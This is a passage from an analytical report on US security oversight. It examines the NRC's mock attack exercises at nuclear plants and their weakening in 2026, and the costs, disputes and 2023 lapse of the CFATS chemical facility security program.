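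The mock attackers were not very good, and none were trained in terrorist tactics. Sites used their own off-duty guards, guards from other companies, and managers, some of whom had an interest in seeing the defenders win. Most attackers carried rubber guns, so referees had to decide who had been shot, and in one exercise the referees could not tell when anyone had fired.

The NRC's mock attacks also never used all the attacker capabilities in the design basis threat. The official who ran the program told GAO that using certain capabilities would have let the attackers win too often, which might have led to the program's elimination. The 36% failure rate therefore probably understates how often a capable attacker could have succeeded.

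Repairs were also slow. The NRC took an average of 98 days to issue a report, and the reports gave sites an average of 51 more days to fix a problem permanently. A site with a severe weakness had to put temporary protection in place in the meantime.

The NRC objected that GAO was describing a program from before September 11, 2001. In its written reply, the NRC said that the report lacked balance and that its oversight was far broader than GAO had recognized. GAO answered that the NRC had suspended its routine security inspections and mock attacks after September 11, so GAO could assess only the old program.

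### Who should run the tests

The industry tried to take over the tests before GAO examined them. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) gives a critic's account of the dispute. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the mock attackers had achieved their objective at 27 of those 57 (47%). The industry pressed the NRC to end the program, and the agency did so that summer. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent. The NRC restored the program after other dissenters leaked their concerns to the press.

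Lyman's and GAO's counts are hard to reconcile. If both used the same definition of failure, guards lost in only 2 of the last 23 evaluations. Twelve of those 23 were probably second visits, so plants may have learned from their first test. Alternatively, the two counts may have measured different things.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to Lyman, the NRC was about to adopt the proposal when the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to hold exercises at least every three years, to simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable, and to deal with any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

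The choice of mock attackers had already created a conflict of interest. GAO had recommended using attackers trained in terrorist tactics, and the NRC left it to the Nuclear Energy Institute to set up such a force. Testifying to Congress for GAO, Wells (2004) reported in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the institute chose a company that supplied the guards at about half of the sites due for testing. The attackers would therefore often face their own colleagues, and their employer could lose a customer if the attackers won convincingly.

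The same company's guards had recently scored unusually well in a mock attack at an Energy Department site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The department's inspector general found signs that they might have cheated, perhaps on many tests going back to the mid-1980s. The allegations included studying the attack plans beforehand, switching off the sensors that registered hits, parking trucks in the attackers' way and putting extra guards on duty. Each would have raised the score without making the site safer on an ordinary day.

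The NRC responds that it supervises the attackers closely. Its inspectors write the scenarios and check the attackers' briefings. In its report for 2018, the NRC acknowledged that people with a background in nuclear security might have a conflict of interest, but said it checked for this regularly and had found none.

The exercises mattered a great deal in 2004 because the NRC was approving new plans for every site in six months, mostly through paper reviews. GAO read 12 of the drafts. They consisted almost entirely of an industry template and described defensive positions only as "where necessary". None gave the guards' locations or the time they would need to get into position. Those details were in separate procedures that the NRC did not plan to read before approving the plans. NRC officials told GAO that the main purpose of a plan was to commit the site to following the rules. On that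 view, approving a plan establishes the site's obligations to the regulator, and an exercise is needed to test whether its defenses work.

Testing security at the plants took years, and by November 2005 the NRC had inspected 20 of the 65 sites under its new program. The sites had generally performed well, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). GAO auditors watched three of the inspections, and at one of them a lapse in protecting the attack scenario may have let the guards know what to expect.

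### Results since 2018

Guards now rarely lose. In 2025 the NRC held 33 exercises, having canceled three others because of bad weather and a government shutdown. It also published full results for 2018 and, in the reports of the NRC for 2023 and the NRC for 2024, for the rest of the latest three-year cycle:

| Year | Exercises held | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
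| 2018 | 41 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 35 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 38 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 33 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Between 2018 and 2025 there were never more than two ineffective exercises in a year, and there were eight in total.

Two failures in 33 exercises is a rate of 6%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 20%, assuming every exercise had the same independent chance of failure. The rise from zero failures in 2024 to two in 2025 is therefore very weak evidence of a real change. The whole cycle from 2023 to 2025 gives a better estimate. It had 3 failures in 106 exercises, or 3%, with an interval of about 0.6% to 8%.

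A fair comparison with the 1990s counts failures per inspection, because a site then failed if its guards lost any of several mock attacks. The three failures came from 55 inspections, so if no site failed twice, about 5% of inspections included a failure, compared with 36% in the 1990s. Lyman, a critic of the NRC's present policy, agrees that performance has improved significantly since then, but estimates that 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year.

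The improvement is probably real, because the test became harder in several ways. The attackers are now trained, the NRC made the design basis threat tougher in 2003, and sites can no longer bring in extra guards for the day. But better plans were only one of many changes at the plants after 2001. The plants also hired guards, built barriers and installed detection equipment, and then practiced against the same kind of test every three years. The record therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better plans.

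There is much less evidence on theft. The NRC held no inspections at sites with weapons-usable uranium in 2023, one in 2024 and one in 2025, and it combines their results with those of the power plants. None of the exercises in 2024 was ineffective. The findings that followed the two failures in 2025 show that both happened at power plants, because the NRC does not use that type of finding for the uranium sites.

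Failing an exercise also has mild formal consequences. The NRC grades inspection findings by color, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red (high significance). Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a green finding, which requires no further NRC action once the licensee has corrected the problem.

### What a pass means

An effective exercise shows that a site's guards could stop one attack, on one day, by the kind of attacker the NRC told them to expect. They may do worse against a larger or better-armed group. The NRC leaves defense against such groups to the government.

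Two exercises can also miss a weakness. If attackers would succeed at a site one time in five, the site would pass both exercises 64% of the time. In the example of the building with ten ways in, an attacking team that picked two at random would try the faulty loading door 20% of the time. The NRC's inspectors should do much better, because they study the site first and aim for its weak points, but they could still overlook the door.

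The NRC says it gives notice for safety reasons. A surprise attack on a site full of armed guards could get someone killed, and the licensee needs time to bring in a second team of guards and people to supervise the exercise. The NRC also considers the exercises the most realistic test possible short of an actual attack. Both points are reasonable, but guards who know the date will be awake, at their posts and at full strength. The exercise is therefore a good way to test whether the strategy can work, but it gives little evidence of whether the strategy would have worked on an ordinary night.

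### Sleeping guards

Routine inspections provide some evidence about security on ordinary days. In its 2003 report, GAO described a guard an inspector found asleep on duty for more than half an hour. At another plant, an officer who had been in a different part of the site falsified records to show checks on vital doors. At a third, guards let people in without searching them, although detectors had found metal in their clothing.

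The NRC treated each of these as a "non-cited violation", which required no written reply from the licensee and no visit to check that it had fixed the problem. It issued 72 non-cited security violations in 2000 and 2001 and no cited ones. It classed the sleeping guard as a minor violation partly because nobody had attacked the plant while the guard was asleep. The NRC told GAO that such problems were "relatively minor" and that its approach encouraged licensees to find and correct their own faults. GAO pointed out that NRC inspectors, not the licensees, had found the faults in the cases it described.

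In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep in the room where they were supposed to be ready to respond to an attack, and the New York television station WCBS obtained the videos. The NRC had received a written warning about sleeping guards at the plant months earlier. It had passed the warning to the plant's operator, Exelon, which looked into it and reported that it could not confirm the claim.

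A colleague with a camera exposed this. A good plan or a mock attack scheduled in advance probably would not have. Peach Bottom also shows the risk of relying on a company to investigate itself, even when someone has told it what to look for.

### Computer security

Since 2022 the NRC's regular inspections have also covered cybersecurity, and have turned up more problems there than in any other area. In 2025 it accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants:

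| Year | All findings at power plants | Cybersecurity findings | Cybersecurity findings per completed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 165 | 94 (57%) | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 121 | 56 (46%) | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 61 | 41 (67%) | 1.6 |

The NRC expects findings to keep falling as licensees' programs mature, and the falling rate per inspection fits that explanation. But in June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items that each procedure requires, unless a licensee performed badly. Findings outside cybersecurity fell from 65 in 2024 to 20 in 2025, though inspectors completed 285 procedures in each year. The drop may reflect better security at the plants or less checking by inspectors. The NRC attributes part of the overall fall in findings to the change in its inspections.

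Nearly all the inspectors' findings were of very low significance, and the NRC keeps the details secret. A finding means that a plant broke a rule or fell short of its own standard, but unlike a force-on-force exercise, it doesn't show whether an intruder could get in. The NRC publishes no count of mock cyberattacks that succeeded or failed, so the public evidence on cybersecurity is closer to GAO's audits of chemical facilities than to the results of those exercises.

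### The 2026 changes

In February 2026 NRC staff proposed cutting back these inspections. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King 2026), by the agency's executive director for operations, would reduce the number of inspection procedures from eleven to four. Inspectors would spend between 149 and 170 hours a year on security at each plant, down from about 287. Cybersecurity inspections would take place every three years instead of every two and average at least 21 hours a year, down from about 35.

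The staff argued that the old procedures checked compliance requirement by requirement and paid too little attention to how well a plant's security worked overall. They also said that under the new procedures, inspectors might miss violations in areas the NRC considers less risky and might be slower to find cybersecurity problems that licensees had not found themselves.

For the mock attacks, the staff wanted to:

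- hold two NRC-run exercises in a single visit;
- let licensees write the detailed scenarios, using targets and attack routes chosen by the NRC and subject to its approval;
- stop grading exercises as effective or ineffective, and stop treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself;
- limit how many of the design basis threat's features one scenario can combine, using a scoring method that the industry would develop and the NRC would review;
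- stop staging certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unattended openings in a security boundary.

King argued for dropping the grades because they had created a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, when the aim should be to find and fix weaknesses. Coglianese and Lazer's model gives this some support, because a firm has less reason to search for problems if it will be punished for what it finds. But the licensee would still have to pay for the repairs, so it would still have a reason to prefer an easy test. The staff acknowledged that the change could look like reduced accountability.

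The last two items resemble what the NRC did in the 1990s, when it left out capabilities that would have made the attackers too successful. The staff replied that a limit would keep scenarios realistic and within what a private guard force can reasonably face, and that the Energy Department uses a similar scoring method. They would check unattended openings through other inspections. But an informed intruder looks for weak points like these, and an inspector who examines an opening on paper learns less than a team that tries to get through it.

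The commissioners approved most of the package in early April but went further on the exercises. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the memo that records their decision, keeps to one NRC-run exercise at each site in the 2026–2028 cycle, plus one that the licensee runs while NRC inspectors watch. After that, the NRC would observe a single licensee-run exercise and hold none of its own. Staff must present a transition plan by June 2028. The NRC issued the new inspection procedure for the exercises on June 5, 2026.

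King's paper had argued for two exercises because one may end quickly, involve few guards or test only one narrow route. Lyman points out that it had not offered the commissioners the option of giving up NRC-run exercises. Some in the industry thought even two were too many. The NRC says in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* that the changes keep the basic goals of security inspection with about half the resources, and follow instructions from Congress and the president.

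The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* quotes Lyman calling the replacement a "stage-managed event". Lyman also considers the decision legally dubious, since the 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations. The agency's lawyers did not object to the staff's package, but that package kept the NRC in charge of the exercises. A court may have to decide whether watching a licensee's exercise counts as conducting an evaluation.

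The history gives some reason to agree with the critics about independence. Under the new arrangement, the commissioners expect the NRC to stop providing the mock adversary force and the laser equipment, so a licensee could eventually choose the attackers as well as the defenders. An observer can spot an obviously feeble attack but may find it harder to notice that the attackers avoided the weakest door. The commissioners told staff to look for unintended consequences of the NRC's withdrawal from this role.

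The commissioners also told staff to respond promptly if security declines, but a decline will be harder to detect. A site where attackers would succeed one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single exercise, compared with a 64% chance of passing two. Across the industry, about 55 exercises in three years would produce one or two failures at the recent rate, and about three if the rate doubled. But even at the recent rate, there would be about a one-in-five chance of three or more failures. Without the old grades, the NRC will also no longer have a count of ineffective exercises to report to Congress.

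## Disputes over whether the chemical program was worth having

The chemical program left no record of mock attacks like the NRC's, so people arguing about its value had to rely on other evidence. The day before CFATS was due to expire in July 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to approve a two-year extension by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Their exchange is in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023).

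Supporters included CISA, most of Congress and the chemical industry's main trade associations. They argued that CFATS had made facilities more secure, led many companies to give up dangerous chemicals, and checked staff for terrorist ties. Senator Rand Paul said that nobody had examined whether the program worked and that it duplicated others. Environmental and labor groups thought the program was too weak.

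### The 60% improvement

A month after the program lapsed, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said the program had improved the security posture of high-risk facilities by 60%, according to MeriTalk. CISA wrote in HSToday that the average improvement was "nearly sixty percent" over 15 years but did not explain how it calculated the figure.

The figure probably compares the score that DHS gave each security plan when a company first submitted it with the plan's score after approval. A company could raise its score by buying an alarm, but perhaps also by describing an existing alarm that it had left out of its first draft.

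The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If a site's score rises from 50 to 80, it has improved by 60%. If DHS had given every site 50 more points to begin with, the same changes would have raised the score from 100 to 130, an improvement of 30%. Neither percentage measures how much the changes reduce a thief's chance of success.

CISA's inspection figures are better evidence. It was carrying out about 160 inspections a month, and in more than a third of them inspectors found security gaps, which companies then had to address in their plans. GAO's examples include unmonitored intrusion detectors and missing background checks, which companies had not fixed on their own. It is now hard to tell how serious the gaps were, because GAO found in 2026 that CISA no longer kept its inspection data in a reliable form.

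### What companies paid

DHS originally expected CFATS to cost companies $8.5 billion by 2015, as GAO reported in 2007. CISA's *Retrospective Analysis of the 2007 Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020) replaced the forecast's assumptions with data from the program's first ten years. It put the cost 83% lower, with both totals in 2017 dollars and discounted at 7% a year:

| Cost to companies over ten years | 2007 forecast ($ million) | 2020 estimate ($ million) |
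|---|---|---|
| Security measures, such as fences and cameras | 6,126 | 112 |
| Site security officers' time | 2,322 | 953 |
| Personnel and readiness | 977 | 458 |
| Surveys, assessments and plans | 401 | 115 |
| Other | 12 | 45 |
| **Total** | **9,838** | **1,682** |

The average high-risk facility paid about $487,000 over the decade. The average ranged from about $420,000 in tiers 3 and 4 to $1.39 million in tier 1. A facility that only had to file a survey paid about $3,300.

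DHS had expected 5,000 high-risk facilities, but there were 3,216. It had also expected 62% of them to need protection against a chemical release, which costs more than protection against theft, but only 24% did. Most of the difference in cost, though, came from security measures, because many companies already had fences and alarms and others met the standards more cheaply than DHS had assumed.

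The low cost weakens the complaint that CFATS was a heavy burden, but it also raises doubts about how much security the program added. Companies spent $112 million on new measures over ten years, or about $35,000 per high-risk facility. CISA credits the program with tens of thousands of new measures, including cameras, locks, training and community outreach. Both figures can be right if most of the measures were cheap. A $200 lock might do more good than a new fence, but we can't determine that from the spending or the number of measures.

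The estimate is probably too low. Chemical Facility Security News' *Retrospective CFATS Cost Analysis* (2020) found no cybersecurity costs in the study. The study also leaves out the government's costs. According to GAO, the program received more than $1 billion in appropriations from fiscal year 2007 through 2020.

### Would companies have done it anyway?

Paul told the Senate that "every company has a self-incentive to protect hazardous chemicals". He argued that insurers had made companies put up fences before 9/11, and that without the program "they would still all have fences and barbed wire".

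CISA's cost study partly supports this, because it found that companies had installed many of their security measures before the rule took effect. CISA could not tell whether they had done so as part of normal business or because they expected regulation.

But Farmer's distinction between private and social cost implies that a company has an incentive to prevent only its own losses. An insurer likewise has an incentive to prevent only the losses its policy covers. Paul's argument is therefore stronger for measures that also protect the company's property, such as fences, than for measures that mainly protect other people.

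Paul also complained that the Senate homeland security committee had held no hearings on the program's effectiveness since Congress last authorized it. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS and Congress* (2023) agreed that there had been no oversight hearing in that Congress or the previous one, but added that Paul, as the committee's senior Republican, could probably have had one by asking. The committee had heard from the program's officials in June 2018, when DHS's David Wulf submitted *Written Testimony* (2018). The lack of hearings shows that Congress was not paying attention, but it doesn't show whether the program worked.

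Paul offered to let the CFATS extension pass if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would have required GAO to check new bills for overlap with existing programs. Peters refused because that bill was unrelated and needed more work.

### Did it duplicate other programs?

Paul told the Senate that GAO had found "much of this program to be duplicative" in 2021. GAO's report that January compared the 18 CFATS standards with the requirements and guidance of eight other federal programs:

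| Program | CFATS standards with a counterpart (of 18) | High-risk CFATS facilities also covered |
|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard port security | 18 | Almost none; excluded from CFATS by law |
| Pipeline security (voluntary) | 17 | 28 |
| Transport of hazardous materials | 16 | GAO could not match the records |
| EPA accident prevention | 13 | At least 200 |
| EPA hazardous waste | 13 | At least 250 |
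| Explosives licensing | 11 | At least 75 |
| Rail security | 11 | No list of regulated sites |
| Drinking water systems | 10 | None; excluded from CFATS by law |

GAO found that at least 550 of about 3,300 high-risk facilities, or 16%, were also covered by another program. The true number may be higher because the same company could be listed as "XYZ" in one agency's database and "XYZ, Inc." in another's.

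GAO's method favored Paul's side because it counted a match if another program's rule could have a similar effect, even if the rule had a different purpose. For example, the EPA requires some plants to control who enters hazardous areas, to keep support staff from wandering in. GAO matched this requirement to six CFATS standards, although EPA officials said they had not designed their rules to stop criminals. Even so, only three of the eight programs had anything comparable to the CFATS cybersecurity standard, and only four had anything comparable to the background check standard. CFATS was the only federal program that dealt exclusively with the security of chemical facilities.

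The programs did duplicate some work, mostly paperwork. A company could meet the CFATS training standard by describing training it had given under transport rules, but DHS's guidance did not specify which material companies could reuse. GAO made seven recommendations, including clarifying that guidance and identifying the facilities subject to several programs. It did not recommend ending CFATS, so the phrase "much of this program" overstates what GAO found.

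### Why companies wanted to keep it

Peters read out a list of supporters that included Dow, BASF, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and trade associations for chemical distributors, farm retailers and fertilizer makers. Companies rarely ask Congress to keep regulating them, but these had several reasons.

Chemical companies could not replace the program's terrorist vetting themselves. Eric Byer, who led the distributors' association, told Axios, "That's not something we can do from a private-sector perspective." Companies had already paid to write their plans and install equipment, so ending the program would save them only the running costs. A single national standard also spared them from different rules in each state. The inspectors were useful too. Company representatives later told GAO that they could discuss weaknesses candidly with their CISA contacts, without fear of penalties.

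Paul's less flattering explanation was that big companies like regulation because it keeps smaller competitors out. The cost figures make this plausible. Site security officers' time accounted for 57% of the total, and a small firm cannot cut that cost in proportion to its size. At the tier 3 average, the chlorine warehouse would spend the equivalent of about $56,000 a year, a lot for a business with twelve employees. But not all the supporters were large manufacturers.

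Industry support is good evidence that companies could tolerate the rule but weak evidence that it stopped thieves, because a company that expects little enforcement might support an ineffective rule just as readily.

### Safer chemicals and water plants

Security Magazine argued that the thousands of facilities that cut or eliminated hazardous chemicals to leave the program had "undoubtedly made America safer". These reductions are probably the supporters' best evidence, because a chemical can't be stolen from a site that no longer has it. By DHS's own count, more than 3,000 facilities left the high-risk group by making such changes.

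Some companies would have reduced their stocks anyway for business reasons. Others may have stayed just under the threshold and taken more deliveries, which moves part of the risk onto the road. The benefit also came mainly from the threshold rather than the plans, because companies reduced their stocks to avoid writing and following a plan.

Environmental and labor groups wanted DHS to be able to require safer chemicals. DHS could not require any particular measure, so it could not make a company replace chlorine gas with a less dangerous disinfectant. The voluntary reductions only partly address this criticism. Companies had a reason to switch when switching cost less than compliance, but the most dangerous sites may have been those where switching cost much more. A requirement would not have worked everywhere either, since a company that sells chlorine cannot stop handling it.

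The groups also objected that Congress had exempted water plants. GAO found that more than 1,600 water and wastewater plants had enough of a listed chemical to have come under CFATS without the exemption. The other federal rules covering these plants had no counterpart to the CFATS standards on security training, background checks, specific new threats, and extra protection when the general threat rises. DHS told GAO that most of these plants did not have to take security measures that matched their risk.

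DHS rated only about 7% of the facilities that filed surveys as high-risk. At that rate, about 110 of the 1,600 water plants would have been rated high-risk, though the real number could be higher because many water plants store chlorine close to the people they serve. GAO recommended that DHS and the EPA assess the gap in protection, but the EPA disagreed.

### Thirteen matches

In an August 2026 letter, which GAO published with its report the following month, DHS wrote that the program had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the government's terrorist watchlist, or about 1 in 38,500. CISA spent roughly $500,000 a year on vetting for about eight years, so the government paid around $308,000 per match. That figure excludes companies' costs for collecting and submitting names.

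The match rate may be even lower. CISA officials told GAO that 500,000 was the number of people under continuous vetting when the program expired. If so, the total over the program's life was larger, because companies regularly added and removed names.

A match doesn't show that the program prevented an attack, because the watchlist contains people whom the government considers possible terrorist threats, and someone on it may never have planned any violence. DHS's letter does not say whether the 13 already had access to chemicals, whether they lost it, or whether any of them intended harm. The authorities already knew about these people, so they learned from a match only that the person worked at a chemical facility or wanted to.

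However, the small number of matches does not show that vetting was worthless, because someone who expects a watchlist check may not apply for the job and so never appears in the figures. If an insider theft would cost society $1 billion, the $4 million that CISA spent was worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of one by at least 0.4 percentage points over the eight years.

Four months after the lapse, a CISA official said that the agency would likely have found a suspected terrorist in that time, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*. CISA estimated that it would have vetted about 41,000 new people in those months. At a rate of 13 matches per 500,000 people, that gives about one expected match and a 66% chance of at least one. A rate of 13 matches in about seven and a half years gives a 43% chance of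 at least one match in any four months. The official's claim was therefore reasonable but uncertain.

### Eight attacks in 46 years

Terrorists have rarely attacked American chemical facilities. *Terrorist Attacks Targeting Critical Infrastructure in the United States, 1970-2015* (Miller 2016) counts 2,055 attacks on critical infrastructure in the Global Terrorism Database, which University of Maryland researchers compile mainly from news reports. Eight of those attacks were on the chemical sector, and none of the eight killed anyone.

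Attacks on chemical sites were already rare before CFATS. Ackerman, Bale and Moran's *Assessing Terrorist Motivations for Attacking Critical "Chemical" Infrastructure*, a 2004 study for DHS, searched a worldwide catalog of 1,874 incidents going back to 1933. It found so few attacks on chemical sites that it warned against drawing patterns from them. Some entries were not attacks. One was an accidental explosion that killed 17 people at a Texas plant in 1990, for which a group claimed responsibility.

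Miller does not give the years of the eight attacks, so it is unclear how many happened before the program and how many during it. Even if none happened under CFATS, that would be weak evidence that the program worked. At the average rate of eight attacks in 46 years, the chance of no attacks between 2007 and 2015 would be 21% if the program had no effect and 46% if it halved the rate. Attacks on infrastructure of all kinds had also been declining since the 1970s, long before CFATS began.

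Miller's count of attacks ends in 2015, so it does not cover the years after the program lapsed. A count for those years would not settle whether losing the program raised the risk. At the average rate in Miller's count, three years would pass without an attack 59% of the time, and 35% of the time if losing the program had doubled the risk.

The database is also a poor test of protection against theft, the threat that put most high-risk facilities in the program. It classifies an attack by its target, so if someone stole chlorine from a warehouse and released it in a subway, it would list the incident as an attack on transportation. It also excludes plots that nobody tried to carry out, including any that good security deterred.

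Whether CFATS was worth its cost depends on how likely a major attack was without it and how much the program reduced that chance. Companies and the government together spent roughly $2.7 billion on CFATS, although the two estimates cover slightly different periods. If the worst plausible attack would cost $50 billion, the program had to reduce the chance of one by about 5 percentage points to pay for itself. It cost too much if the chance without it was only 1%, but was well worth the money if the chance was 20% and the program halved it. There have been too few attacks to rule out either estimate.

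## What the 2023 lapse of the chemical program can and cannot show

On the day CFATS ended, about 3,200 high-risk facilities stopped having to follow their security plans. Attacks on chemical sites are too rare to show whether the program worked. Comparing security at those facilities before and after the lapse could have helped, but nobody did this. A decline would have meant that the program had probably been keeping security higher, while no change would have supported Senator Paul's view that companies protect their chemicals anyway.

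### A program with an end date

Congress never made CFATS permanent. *Chemical Plants Must Be Safe From Attack* (Roll Call, June 2009) was an appeal by members of Congress who had introduced a bill to do so, because DHS's authority was due to expire that fall. Congress kept extending the program instead, four times according to a trade association leader who spoke to the news service 3E. One extension lasted only 15 months, according to a House speech published by Vote Smart.

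The 2023 bill, the *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2023*, would only have moved the program's end date from 2023 to 2025. The House passed it 409 to 1 on July 25. Two Democrats and two Republicans had introduced a Senate version, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. But the Senate was about to leave for its August recess, so Senator Rand Paul's objection was enough to block the bill, and the program's authority expired on the night of July 27.

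The lapse therefore provides little evidence about the program's merits, but its timing would have helped a researcher. Congress let the program end for reasons unrelated to any change in security at the sites, so a change afterwards would be easier to attribute to the lapse. Companies also had little warning. Even Mark Green, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, seemed surprised, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

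Many people expected the program to return. Axios predicted that Congress would probably renew it in September. A company that expected inspectors back within weeks had good reason to keep its security measures in place, so evidence from the first few months may understate the effect of ending the program permanently.

### What stopped and what replaced it

CISA set out the immediate changes in a notice on *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, and the union that represents inspectors gave Bloomberg Government further details:

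| Activity | Before the lapse | After the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting chemicals | Mandatory above the threshold quantities | No duty to report |
| Security plans | Companies had to carry out approved plans | Companies could change or drop them |
| Inspections | About 160 a month | CISA canceled those it had scheduled |
| Enforcement | Orders, fines and closure | No power to enforce |
| Terrorist vetting | Required for staff with access to restricted areas or critical assets | CISA stopped checking names |
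| Advice | From CFATS inspectors and ChemLock | From ChemLock, for companies that asked |

After the chemical program lapsed in 2023, a chlorine warehouse could cancel its alarm contract, let a new driver into the storage cage without a watchlist check, and buy fifty more cylinders without telling DHS.

ChemLock is a voluntary service that CISA started in November 2021, mainly for sites that had dangerous chemicals but were not high-risk. It offers free security assessments, training and practice exercises. After the lapse, CISA moved its roughly 100 chemical inspectors to ChemLock. Murray, then CISA's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that the service was "in no way a replacement for CFATS". One reason is that the companies that ask for an assessment are probably not the ones that most need a mandate.

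Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse, reasoning that companies were unlikely to tear down their fences. Matt Fridley of Brenntag, a large chemical distributor, said that his company would keep its plans but that companies under financial pressure might not (Kinnard and Santana, *The US government is eager to restore powers to keep dangerous chemicals*, Associated Press).

Both could be right, because some measures are cheaper to keep than others. A fence costs little once it is up, but alarm monitoring, drills and a security officer's time cost money every year. A company could stop paying for these and still keep its fence for decades. CISA's own study had found that officers' time made up more than half of what companies spent on the program.

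### Counting the work that CISA did not do

Four months after the lapse, Murray estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired chemicals that needed better protection, and that hundreds of security gaps had gone unidentified. The second estimate follows from CISA's earlier inspection figures, since a third of four months' inspections is more than 210. By January 2024, Murray estimated that more than 900 inspections had been missed, according to 3E.

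These figures measure the work CISA could not do during the lapse, not the security of the sites. They would be the same whether every company had kept its guards or dismissed them. The estimate of missed gaps also assumes that companies found none of them on their own.

Murray's other complaint is stronger. CISA no longer had accurate information about where the dangerous chemicals were, because companies had stopped reporting them. Its records become more outdated as sites open, close and change what they store.

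### What GAO could find out

Before the program ended, Green asked GAO to study what would happen if it did. "I guess we'll find out this way," Green told Bloomberg Government. GAO began a review of chemical security in February 2025 and published it in September 2026 for the committee Green had chaired.

GAO interviewed CISA officials, the council that represents chemical companies to the government, three trade associations and six companies. It also visited five of the companies, at one site each. It picked the companies from the list of high-risk facilities, using criteria such as membership in the council, a location near GAO's staff or a recommendation from CISA. GAO warns that their views do not represent the whole industry.

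Some interviewees also had reason to favor the program. At least two of the three associations had lobbied to keep CFATS, and one of the six companies was Brenntag, whose security director had publicly called the lapse a shame. However, a company that had let its security slip would be unlikely to tell a government auditor. Such interviews are a good way to learn what companies miss about the program, but they don't reliably show how well companies now guard their chemicals.

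The companies missed the terrorist vetting most, but they also missed the CISA staff who knew their sites. When an illegal campfire outside one company's facility spread to the perimeter fence, the company's CISA contact brought together the police, the fire department, a hazardous materials team, social services and the railroad that owned the land next door. The company said it would not otherwise have known whom to call.

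CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed how ending the program had affected security. Its officials described the effect as the loss of measures meant to keep terrorists from using dangerous chemicals as weapons. This describes what the program did, but not how many of those measures companies kept.

GAO also considered analyzing the program's old records of inspections and violations but judged them too unreliable to use. Even reliable records would have covered only the period before July 2023, because CISA stopped collecting them when the program ended.

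### The loss of staff two years later

The number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 in September 2025:

| CISA division | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2025 | Authorized posts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure Security, which assesses facilities | 71 | 28 | 80 |
| Integrated Operations, which analyzes intelligence and coordinates responses | 143 | 24 | 127 |
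| **Total** | **214** | **52** | **207** |

The 2025 figures leave out people who were on leave before departing under the government's deferred resignation programs. Most of the posts still formally existed, but three-quarters were vacant.

This drop came with the wider reduction of the federal workforce in 2025. It was not a direct result of the lapse, since 96% of the posts were still filled more than a year afterward. Former CFATS sites lost the mandate in July 2023 but could still get advice from experienced inspectors until 2025, when they lost most of that advice too. Comparing their security in 2022 and 2026 would therefore measure both changes together.

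ChemLock also shrank, as CISA stopped most of its on-site assessments and stopped sending inspectors to support individual facilities. The president's fiscal year 2026 budget proposal would have eliminated ChemLock and cut $40 million and 178 full-time posts from chemical security, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026). ChemLock survived at least in part. Coyle (2026), in *Substack Daily Updates*, noted in January that CISA had announced an introductory class, and DHS was still citing the service in August.

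CISA had also drafted an assessment of risks to the chemical sector by February 2025. The draft was on hold in May 2026 while the administration reviewed the policy that had required it. The last completed assessment dated from 2015.

### Vetting without a mandate

GAO's one recommendation was that CISA find and offer ways for companies to voluntarily have staff checked against the terrorist watchlist, and ask Congress for any authority it needed to do so. GAO suggested that companies might again use other federal vetting programs, such as the one for the Transportation Worker Identification Credential.

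DHS refused, saying that collecting personal data for voluntary checks would raise legal, privacy and resource problems, and that people would need a way to challenge mistakes. These are real difficulties. CISA officials also pointed out that the cost would be hard to predict, because far more than 3,200 facilities might sign up and the number could keep changing.

DHS also argued, less convincingly, that its existing help with personnel security, including ChemLock, already met the intent of the recommendation. Managers can learn from ChemLock how to recognize worrying behavior, but they cannot use it to check whether a new driver is on the watchlist. DHS asked GAO to close the recommendation as implemented, but GAO stood by it.

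### The comparison that nobody made

A researcher could have used chemical sites at ports as a comparison group to separate the effect of the lapse from other changes. The Coast Guard regulates these sites under the Maritime Transportation Security Act, so they were never part of CFATS. Coyle points out in *CFATS is Dead* that the Coast Guard's rules stayed in force after July 2023.

The method is to measure how much security changed in each group and subtract one change from the other. With invented figures:

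| Share of sites with a serious security gap | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former CFATS sites | 33% | 45% | +12 points |
| Port sites | 30% | 32% | +2 points |
| Estimated effect of the lapse | | | +10 points |

The rise at the ports reflects anything that affected both groups, such as a shortage of guards. Subtracting it leaves the part the lapse probably caused.

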